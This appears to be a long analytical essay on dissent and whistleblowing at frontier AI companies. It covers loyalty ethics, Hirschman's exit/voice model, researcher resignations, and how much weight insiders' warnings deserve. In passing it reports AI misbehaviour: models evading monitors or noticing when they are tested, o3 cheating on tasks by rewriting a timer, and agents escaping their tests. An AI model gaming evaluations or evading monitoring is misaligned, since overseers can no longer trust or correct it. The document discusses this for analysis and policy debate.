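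It is also unclear how far employees could enforce these promises. AIWI explains that internal policies usually create no legal rights of their own, and that at-will clauses in American contracts leave managers wide discretion. It also cites research by Kohn and colleagues that people who reported internally bring more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Because most people who report do so internally, the figure may only mean that they run about the same risk as other whistleblowers. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, notes that three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to fix the problem internally. Since most whistleblowers already report internally first, as the companies want, the dispute is mainly about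 what they may do next.

### Do employees owe the company loyalty?

Companies rarely use the word loyalty in their policies, but people often feel that someone who goes to the press has betrayed the team. In her 1980 essay *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, the philosopher Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a mixture of dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation. In her analogy, whistleblowers want to stop the game although they are "neither referee nor coach", and they blow the whistle on their own side.

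Bok thought whistleblowing could still be justified, but that each element of it created a burden. Because whistleblowers are dissenting, they should check their facts and make sure the public really benefits. Because they are breaking with colleagues, they should try the internal routes first, unless there is no time or the people in charge of those routes are the problem. Because they are accusing people, they should be fair and, where possible, willing to put their names to the accusation. She also thought that risks far in the future lacked the immediacy a compelling alarm needs and were hard to pin on particular people. This weakens the case of a researcher who fears what a model will do in 2029 more than that of one who objects to a safety test that a named manager cut short last week.

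Ronald Duska, an American business ethicist, replied that employees owe companies no loyalty. In *Whistleblowing and Employee Loyalty*, from the early 1980s, he argued that loyalty belongs in relationships where people make sacrifices for each other without expecting to be paid, such as families and friendships. He saw a company as a tool for making money. It hires people because they are useful and lets them go when they aren't, so employees have no duty to sacrifice themselves or the public for it. Duska also objected to comparing a company with a team, because players agree to the rules of a game and a loss does little harm to anyone else, while a dangerous product can injure people who never agreed to the risk.

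Duska's argument fits an ordinary business fairly well. The philosopher Robert Larmer objected in 1992 that people can owe loyalty to someone who doesn't return it, and that stopping a company from doing wrong may be the loyal thing to do. His objection has some force at companies that recruit people to a cause. OpenAI's 2018 charter says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Many safety researchers joined because they believed in something like that, and they may well feel loyal to it. But a company that asks for loyalty to its mission has to expect some employees to oppose it out of that loyalty when they think it has abandoned the mission.

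Even if Duska is right that employees owe their company no loyalty, they still owe something to colleagues who spoke frankly to them, and the confidentiality agreement they signed is still a promise. More serious duties can override a promise. Bok argued in her 1982 book *Secrets* that professional confidentiality can't justify hiding plans to harm innocent people. How far a promise of confidentiality binds an AI researcher therefore depends a great deal on what the secret is.

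### Secrets about methods and secrets about risks

The trade-secret argument supports secrecy about methods, such as training recipes, data centre layouts and the details of security systems, but gives little support for secrecy about risks. Disclosing that a model tried to evade its monitors, or that managers gave testers three days instead of three weeks, may embarrass a company and lose it customers, but a rival can't use such facts to build a better model.

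The security arguments justify a little more secrecy than the others. Disclosing that a company guards its weights poorly might attract thieves, and describing an unfixed flaw may help people exploit it. These risks justify leaving out details, waiting for a fix and telling a government first, but they are a poor reason for never admitting that the problem exists. The argument that confidentiality encourages candour mostly supports protecting the identity of the person who wrote the worried message, and duties to shareholders mostly govern when and how the company speaks. The argument that one employee sees too little concerns whether the warning is true, so it carries little weight once someone with the full evidence has confirmed the risk.

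Sometimes, however, the risk comes from the method itself. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) mentions a September 2026 article in The Information, a technology news site, about concerns over how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. The article linked the concerns to a secret technique behind the model. If a training technique makes a model harder to monitor, nobody can fully explain the danger without explaining the technique. A company could still disclose how much its ability to monitor the model had declined.

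Outside evaluators are the companies' main answer to this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic has instead begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and METR will publish its conclusions.

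A review by METR (2026) shows that an outsider can check whether a company is withholding a method or a risk. METR read both the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and the public version, which had five redactions. It asked whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions were accurate, whether they struck a reasonable balance with the public's interest, and whether any of the redactions mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five as protecting intellectual property, and METR accepted the labels, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. The evidence is limited, since it covers only five redactions in one report that Anthropic chose to write.

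OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that it would host four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months. He welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) had recommended continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate problems.

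Apollo will look at whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. It won't judge whether OpenAI should be building such models this quickly. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, even evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

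## Leaving a company or staying to change it

An employee who thinks a company shouldn't be building its models at all can stay and argue, or leave. Most discussion of that choice goes back to Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is mainly about customers but also covers employees, party members and citizens.

### Hirschman's model

Hirschman wanted to explain why Nigeria's railways hadn't improved even though they were losing freight to lorries. The customers who cared most about delays, and would have complained loudest, had already switched to lorries. The state covered the railways' losses, so losing these customers hardly hurt the managers.

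The model starts with an organisation that is getting worse, whose members can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Exit is quick and private, but it shows managers only that something is wrong, not what. Voice takes time, usually needs allies and may fail, but it gives managers much more information. The two are substitutes, because someone with a good alternative elsewhere has less reason to go to the trouble of complaining.

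The employees who care most about quality tend to notice a decline first, so when leaving is easy they leave first. They are also the people who would have complained most persistently and with the best arguments. Suppose three researchers on a team always object when managers cut safety tests short. If two of them take jobs elsewhere, the third has to object alone and will probably do it less often. The tests get shorter, which gives the third a reason to leave too.

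Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation for longer than their other options would justify, in the hope that it will improve. This attachment delays their exit, which gives their complaints time to work. But loyal members still need to be able to leave, since managers listen more carefully to someone who might.

Leaving is very easy for AI researchers. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so a researcher there can move to a rival within weeks. Britain does enforce some, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its London staff to terms of up to a year. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, among them OpenAI's vice-presidents for research and for safety and policy. After they left, OpenAI no longer had them as internal critics, and it faced a new competitor that advertised its caution. Nobody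 knows whether OpenAI would have become a safer company if they had stayed.

The threat to leave can also be powerful. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. They used their leverage to support the chief executive against the board, so employees' leverage alone doesn't make a company more cautious.

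Hirschman pointed out that if every firm in an industry has the same fault, dissatisfied customers just move from one to another. Each firm gains about as many as it loses, so none is under pressure to change. If the fault is the race among frontier AI companies, researchers who move between them likewise put no pressure on them to change.

The other complication is that leaving an organisation doesn't protect people from harm it does to everyone. A researcher who quits an AI company is still affected by its models. Hirschman thought that in such cases people would feel they had to stay to prevent something worse, and that the feeling would grow stronger as the organisation became more dangerous, which makes it a trap. The alternative he described was to resign in protest and fight the organisation from outside.

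### Reasons to stay

Employees who stay can affect the company's work. A safety researcher, for example, helps choose which tests a model must pass. Much alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, also needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power. Few organizations outside the companies have either. This advantage of staying is shrinking slightly now that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to host outside evaluators.

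Some people join for these reasons despite serious worries. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report in 2021 on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe, later left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He explained his decision in a public post that included his views on safety-minded people working at frontier companies. He spoke only for himself but showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, a reasonable courtesy that former employees don't have to extend.

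The other main reason to stay is that the company would replace anyone who left, perhaps with somebody less worried. If so, a resignation wouldn't slow the company and would remove a critic. The blog post *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) makes a simple version of this argument, that Coxon could have done more good from within unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely.

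### Reasons to leave

A researcher who improves the training of models speeds up the race, even if they object to it in meetings. Safety researchers may do so too. Jan Leike, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Its developers wanted AI to follow human intentions, but the method also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract hundreds of millions of users, which drew much more money into the race.

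Researchers who stay also lend the company credibility, and it may hear their criticism without changing course. Hirschman drew on an essay by James Thomson, a former American official, about colleagues who had doubted the Vietnam War. Their superiors gave them a recognised role as the doubters and listened politely. The doubters felt they had done their duty, the superiors felt they had heard both sides, and the war went on. The same could easily happen at an AI company where staff hold lively debates on an internal forum but the release schedule stays the same.

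Employees can guard against that, and against Hirschman's trap, by writing down in advance which decisions would make them resign. Judging fairly whether to resign is much harder once the company has made one of those decisions and a block of their shares is about to vest.

### The replacement argument in numbers

Suppose that a researcher's work on training adds 10 units of risk a year by speeding up the race, and that their objections inside the company prevent 3. A replacement would be 80 per cent as productive and would never object. The company would then add 10 − 3 = 7 units a year if the researcher stays and 8 if they leave. Staying is slightly better, but small changes to the assumptions can reverse the answer.

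| Assumptions | Risk if the researcher stays | Risk if the researcher leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement 80 per cent as productive; objections prevent 3 units | 7 | 8 | Stay |
| The same, but managers ignore the objections | 10 | 8 | Leave |
| As in the top row, but the company recovers only 20 per cent of the lost work | 7 | 2 | Leave |
| As in the top row, but a public warning on leaving prevents 2 units | 7 | 6 | Leave |

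If the company can replace 80 per cent of a researcher's work and the researcher would leave without a public warning, staying is better only if their objections prevent more than 2 units of harm. If the company can replace only 20 per cent, the objections have to prevent more than 8.

How easily a company can replace a researcher who leaves depends on whether its hiring is limited by posts or by talent. If it has 50 posts and a queue of excellent applicants, it will soon fill a vacancy. If it already hires every excellent researcher it can find, any replacement would have been working there anyway, so the company loses nearly all of the departing researcher's output. Pay packages in the hundreds of millions suggest that companies are short of the very best people. The argument that those who leave will be replaced is therefore weakest for the most sought-after researchers, who probably also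 have the most influence if they stay.

People who argue that someone else would do their job if they left often apply this only to the harm they do. But if a replacement would train models nearly as well, a replacement might also do safety research nearly as well. If a safety researcher's work prevents 6 units of risk and the next candidate's would prevent 5, the researcher prevents only 1 additional unit by staying. Anyone who thinks they are easy to replace in building AI but indispensable in making it safe needs a reason for the difference. One possible reason is that a successor who doesn't believe AI is dangerous may not look very hard for dangers.

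Moving to a rival to do the same job doesn't change the total in this example. The old company adds 8 units instead of 7, and the new one adds 7 instead of the 8 it would have added with an ordinary hire. Moving is worthwhile only if the researcher's objections have more influence at the new company or if the work there is different.

The argument also changes when people act together. A company can replace one researcher in a few months, but it can't do the same for 50 who leave in the same week. Each of the 50 might correctly reason that leaving alone would achieve nothing, so all of them would stay, even though leaving together would have slowed the company a great deal.

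Some people reject the whole calculation. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who badly needs work and can have a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams thought that a theory which simply tells George to take the job ignores that each of us is specially responsible for what *we* do. Michael Davis's account of complicity rests on a similar idea. But if a researcher's objections really do make a catastrophe less likely, leaving would protect their own integrity at other people's risk, so George's example is much more persuasive when the effect of staying is small or doubtful.

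### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He moved partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reported that he was leaving the industry.

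"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understood the stakes very well, he said, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He also said that executives and senior researchers who chose their words to sound sensible in the press told him privately that they were afraid.

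Coxon's thread was more hopeful about agreements than the headlines suggested. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down together. He doubted that this would prevent a global race, and thought that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He wanted his colleagues to stop relying on this replacement argument and "call for different conditions".

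Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Its shares begin to vest after six, so he left with none, he told Axios' *Scoop*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. He still had equity in OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), giving up the Anthropic shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions. Giving them up is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

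Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that colleagues sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. He finally left because of the pressure to race and because models were becoming harder to monitor. He said that they now know when someone is testing them, and think about it. He was more clearly a dissenter than a whistleblower, because he reported no hidden breach and, as far as the published thread shows, revealed no secret.

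### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, said in his own thread that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear that less responsible competitors would overtake them. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's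 account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation. He titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title misdescribes Hubinger's warning as a threat, but Newport's reaction is easy to understand. One would expect most people to stop doing work that they think has a one-in-ten chance of contributing to human extinction.

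Hubinger's position makes sense if he also believes that Anthropic stopping would barely reduce the risk, and that his team's work reduces it. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about how dangerous the technology is and that nobody knows how to control it, but they differ over whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly, given what its competitors are doing. The Next Web attributed the difference to the fear that stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least, which Hubinger considered a good enough reason to keep working there and Coxon did not.

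Hubinger and Marks also showed that staff can dissent publicly without leaving, at least at a company that tolerates it. A critic could dismiss Coxon as a junior researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, but the person in charge of the work in question is much harder to dismiss. Their posts gave his warning much of its force, and politicians from both American parties took it up within days. But a company that tolerates such posts can also cite them as proof of its openness, much as the officials in Thomson's essay could point to their doubters.

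### Jan Leike moves from OpenAI to Anthropic

Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 followed Hirschman's sequence much more closely. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Leike later said he had disagreed with the leadership about its priorities for some time, and his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling to get computing power. He resigned when the disagreement reached a breaking point, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

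About two weeks later, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same research. By then, OpenAI had broken up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other groups. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who took over much of its alignment work, also left for Anthropic that August, though he said that OpenAI's leaders had supported the research. Hirschman predicted roughly this pattern, in which the most concerned people leave first and fewer critics remain.

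Leike could continue doing alignment research with frontier models and a large budget, which Coxon gave up by leaving the industry. His move also made companies compete for staff on safety, since one that deprives its alignment team of resources can now expect a rival to hire the team's leaders. But his work then helped Anthropic, which was in the same race. He could credibly argue that OpenAI was neglecting safety, though he would have found it much harder to argue that all the companies should stop.

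Coxon could make that argument because he no longer worked for any of them. Two months after he resigned, he urged a slowdown on stage at Stanford with the political theorist Rob Reich (Grayson, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*). He had no employer to embarrass and no Anthropic shares to lose, although his confidentiality agreements presumably still applied. However, he can no longer put pressure on Anthropic by resigning, and his knowledge of unreleased models began to go out of date the day he left.

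The two men also gave up very different amounts of influence. Leike ran a team at OpenAI and had tried to change the company's priorities before he left. Coxon was new at Anthropic, one of many people working on pretraining, and could probably do little about its strategy from inside. A public warning from someone in his position didn't have to achieve much to be worth more than staying. Hubinger would have to give up leading Anthropic's alignment research to issue the same warning, much of which he has already published without leaving.

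## The case for discounting insiders' warnings

Colleagues at Anthropic confirmed much of what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned in September 2026. Sceptics still doubted his conclusion, and most of their reasons apply to any insider who predicts a catastrophe.

### Forecasts and inside facts

Coxon mainly predicted what the race would make Anthropic do, and he reported no breach. Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere but his prediction was unproven. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he took seriously the chance of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

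Lambert mainly criticized the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research and produces better AI that does the research even faster. People who expect this point out that progress is already fast, that it depends heavily on AI tools, and that those tools beat people in some fields, such as mathematics. They conclude that AI will increasingly work on itself until it beats people at everything relevant. Lambert thinks this badly underrates the human bottlenecks in building models and deciding who gets the computers. He expects "lossy" self-improvement, with real gains that are much smaller than insiders believe.

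Bottlenecks can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, while people do the other 20 per cent at the old speed. A project that took 100 days would then take 28 (20 for people and 8 for AI), making research about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could make it only five times faster. But at 3.6 times the speed, a year's progress would take a little over three months, which is alarming enough if nobody can properly monitor today's models. If people had to do only 5 per cent of the work, the same AI would speed research up about sevenfold. The speedup therefore depends heavily on how much work people still have to do, which company staff can see better than Lambert can.

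The other reply is that Coxon also reported some facts. He told Axios that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs", which his colleagues could have contradicted. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, publicly agreed with most of what Coxon had said, then published a plan to keep building. The software blogger paddo (2026) concluded in *I Agree With Jacob* that the disagreement was never about the facts. This is true of Coxon and Amodei, but most of what they agree on is a forecast, which Lambert rejects. Agreement among people who work together is good evidence of what they have all seen, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

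The Trump administration had already dismissed forecasts of this kind. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the leading models were performing at similar levels. Some well-known scenarios did assume a single runaway leader. Coxon, however, was worried about a race between companies of similar strength, which is usually more intense than a race with a clear leader.

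### Fear as advertising

A company that says its product might end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful. The journalist Casey Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that this makes AI companies poor messengers. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), he wrote that people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit them. He added that Anthropic's sense of doom helps it attract talent. When Coxon resigned, the company was worth $965 billion and preparing to go public.

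In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The theory is that expensive safety rules hurt start-ups more than large companies. Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. He also said that when a huge company asks for safety rules, the government should ask whom the rules would benefit.

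It is reasonable to ask whether warnings are promotion when they come from a chief executive who says that AI is very dangerous and that his own company should build it. This is a weaker objection to Coxon, who said that neither of his employers should be racing and who had no Anthropic shares, though he still had equity in OpenAI. The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are promotion. Newton notes that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said in a 2022 talk that an AI that thought it could kill us would do so. Claude didn't exist then, and there was no stock market listing to promote.

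The warnings also invited measures that a company would not want its marketing to provoke. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A large company might profit from rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but not from a ban on what it is trying to build. If financial interest is a reason to discount the people who warn, it is also a reason to discount investors who call the warnings fear-mongering, such as the venture capitalist Sacks.

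### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Lambert accepts that a substantial group of employees at frontier companies hold views like Coxon's, though he isn't sure it is a majority. He thinks many staff, especially at Anthropic, are "out of touch" and work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. Friends of his outside the two companies commonly say the same, which is fairly weak evidence. But people who join a company because they fear AI, and then spend all day with others who fear it, probably do become more certain.

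The public also hears mostly from one side, because people who think their company is doing well have no reason to resign in protest. Outsiders who see five warnings from a company can't tell whether 50 people there are alarmed and 10 per cent of them spoke, or 500 are alarmed and 1 per cent did. Outsiders may also read too much into ordinary job changes. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, observed that people often take an AI researcher's departure as a signal even when the researcher leaves quietly.

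Some senior insiders weren't alarmed. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

People who take the warnings seriously usually cite Samuel Marks's remark that Anthropic's most senior employees are the most concerned. That counts against the theory that the warnings come only from a few unhappy junior employees. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, so its most senior people were the most worried to begin with. Marks's remark is therefore better evidence that Anthropic's leaders are sincere than that they are right. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* don't settle the matter either, since they asked only for help in making a slowdown possible. An anonymous survey of staff at each company, broken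 down by team and seniority, would be much more informative than counting posts on X.

### How Coxon's announcement was planned

Lambert called the resignation "opportunistic media coordination", whereas some critics treated it as a political campaign. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted. Lambert also suspected, without offering evidence, that Coxon had told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo came out on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, which made the publicity look very well planned, but Lambert thought that nobody involved had expected the news to spread so far.

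Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had insisted that he wasn't working with any third-party organisation. On 24 September, the American technology news site Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. One source said the firm had also booked Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigns against building superintelligence, for interviews that would coincide with the announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the site's summary on the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

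There is therefore good evidence that the newspaper was involved in advance, but the evidence for the firm's role comes from anonymous sources. Someone who suddenly receives hundreds of interview requests might reasonably accept help with them. If the firm booked Soares beforehand, though, campaigners knew what was coming. If Coxon also denied getting help when he was getting it, people would have good reason to trust him a little less on matters they can't check. They would have no more reason to doubt Hubinger, who reached the same view years earlier.

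Planning helps explain how far a message spreads, but its reach has little to do with whether it is true. Lichtenberg cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million views and Coxon's reached 169 million by paddo's count, but the larger audience doesn't show that Coxon's warning was better supported.

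### Do insiders know more?

PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) noted that Coxon was echoing concerns raised inside and outside the industry. Surveys give some idea of how far apart the two groups are. In the largest, in late 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-term predictions.

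| Who | Chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.4% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Within 100 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, 2024 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 30 years |
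| Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within 10 years |
| Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | Not stated |

The insiders in the table are much more worried than the median researcher, and they expect the danger sooner. But they chose to speak, so they aren't a representative sample of company staff. Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is unusual only for its ten-year deadline. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

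The surveys are a poor standard for judging predicted dates. Only about 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted replied. In the 2022 survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. The superforecasters did badly too. They put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the experts in the tournament put it at 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

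Insiders have done better at predicting what AI would be able to do, and Lambert concedes that they have "been right again and again" about this. But when the tournament's organisers checked its short-term forecasts in 2025, they found no strong link between forecasters' accuracy and how much long-term risk they expected. Someone who is very good at predicting benchmark scores can still overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction.

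It is also hard to tell whether an insider's good forecasts come from inside access or from good judgement. Kokotajlo's most admired forecast is his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. He wrote it before he joined OpenAI, using public information. Employees can see their company's unreleased models, but working there probably tells them much less about what will happen to the world in ten years.

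### Three earlier warnings

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers including Amodei, then at Google, and John Schulman of OpenAI, has held up well. It warned that AI systems would find ways to score highly without doing what their designers wanted. One example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on one set of research tasks, for example by rewriting the timer when asked to make a program faster.

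OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 turned out to be wrong. In February 2019 the company announced this language model but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had called the delay an experiment in responsible publication, and caution that turns out to be unnecessary isn't always a mistake. People have since used much better models for the purposes it feared. But the warning about GPT-2 also brought the model a great deal of publicity, which sceptics have remembered.

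Hinton's mistake is more instructive because so many people now defer to him. In 2016, when he worked part-time at Google, he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025 and offered a record number of training places that year. Hinton predicted what the software would do reasonably well, but not how hospitals, insurers and patients would respond to it.

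Three examples can't show how often insiders are right, and it is too early to judge the biggest warnings. Kokotajlo's forecast of an even chance of human-level AI by 2027 has a year left, and the decade covered by Hubinger's warning has just begun. The AI agents that escaped from their tests in 2026 make the general worry about control more credible, but their escapes fall far short of the outcome Hubinger fears. The examples do suggest that insiders are more reliable when they describe how a system will fail than when they predict what society will do about it.

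### What a warner could disclose

A warning without specific evidence should usually change an outsider's mind only a little. Suppose a sceptic thinks that 2 in every 100 new models are seriously dangerous. At least one employee goes public about 60 per cent of the dangerous models, but also about 20 per cent of the safe ones, since every company employs some worriers. A warning then raises the chance that a given model is dangerous from 2 per cent to about 6. Suppose instead that the employee reports that the model failed a particular test, which half of dangerous models fail but only 2 per cent of safe ones do. The chance then rises from 2 per cent to about 34.

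The most useful thing warners can do is separate what they saw from what they expect. They can say which safeguard managers weakened, roughly when, how much testing time the team asked for and how much it got. If a confidentiality agreement prevents them from saying so, a regulator or an outside evaluator can check the claim and publish a verdict. For what they expect, they can give a probability, a date and earlier signs that would show whether the forecast is on track. "More than 10 per cent within a decade" is better than "the world is in peril", but nobody can score it until 2036. A prediction about what monitors will miss by the end of next year would let people judge the forecaster much sooner.

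The evidence an insider discloses can also weaken their warning. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and published a long conversation with it as proof. Most experts who read it thought that a program trained on human writing would talk that way whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine lost the argument because he had let people check his reasoning, but insiders who want to be believed have to take that risk.

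Researchers who can't yet publish a forecast can still prove later that they made it. They write it down, add a long random string of characters so that nobody can guess the text, and run the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. They publish only the fingerprint. When they release the forecast and the string, anyone can check that the two produce the same fingerprint. They also have to say at the start how many forecasts they have recorded this way, because otherwise someone could record fifty and reveal only the one that came true.

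Insiders who issue warnings should also say what shares they hold, whether they are discussing a job with another employer, and who helped with the announcement. Pirate Wires would have had much less to report if Coxon had listed the newspaper and any firm or campaign he was working with at the end of his thread.

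## The case for a profession or union behind the individual

Most researchers who warn about their employer's conduct do so alone, however carefully they document the warning, and the company can wait for the attention to pass and hire someone else. Some employees, including the staff now trying to unionise Google DeepMind's London office, have concluded that dissenters need to organise to have a chance of winning. Sociologists who study the professions have long made the related point that a hospital doctor can refuse a dangerous instruction much more safely than most engineers can.

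### What gives a doctor or lawyer standing

In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), the sociologist Eliot Freidson described three ways of organising work. In a market, customers decide what they want and whom to pay for it. In a bureaucracy, managers decide. In a profession, the people who do the work decide who is qualified to do it and what counts as doing it well. Hospitals and law firms mix all three, but a doctor who works for a hospital still answers to a body that the hospital doesn't control.

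Four things give a doctor or lawyer standing against an employer:

- **A licence.** The law forbids unlicensed people to do the work, so a hospital can't replace a doctor who refuses an instruction with just anyone.
- **An enforceable code.** The model rules for American lawyers forbid them to let whoever pays them direct their professional judgement. Lawyers who break the rules can lose their licence, so "I'm not allowed to" is a real answer to a manager.
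- **Control of entry.** The profession sets the training and the exams, so any replacement has learned the same code and ought to refuse too.
- **A body that defends members.** The British Medical Association, for example, is also a trade union.

Together, these largely answer the argument that someone else will do the job, which troubles many AI researchers who consider resigning. If everyone qualified to replace you also has to refuse, your refusal can stop the work.

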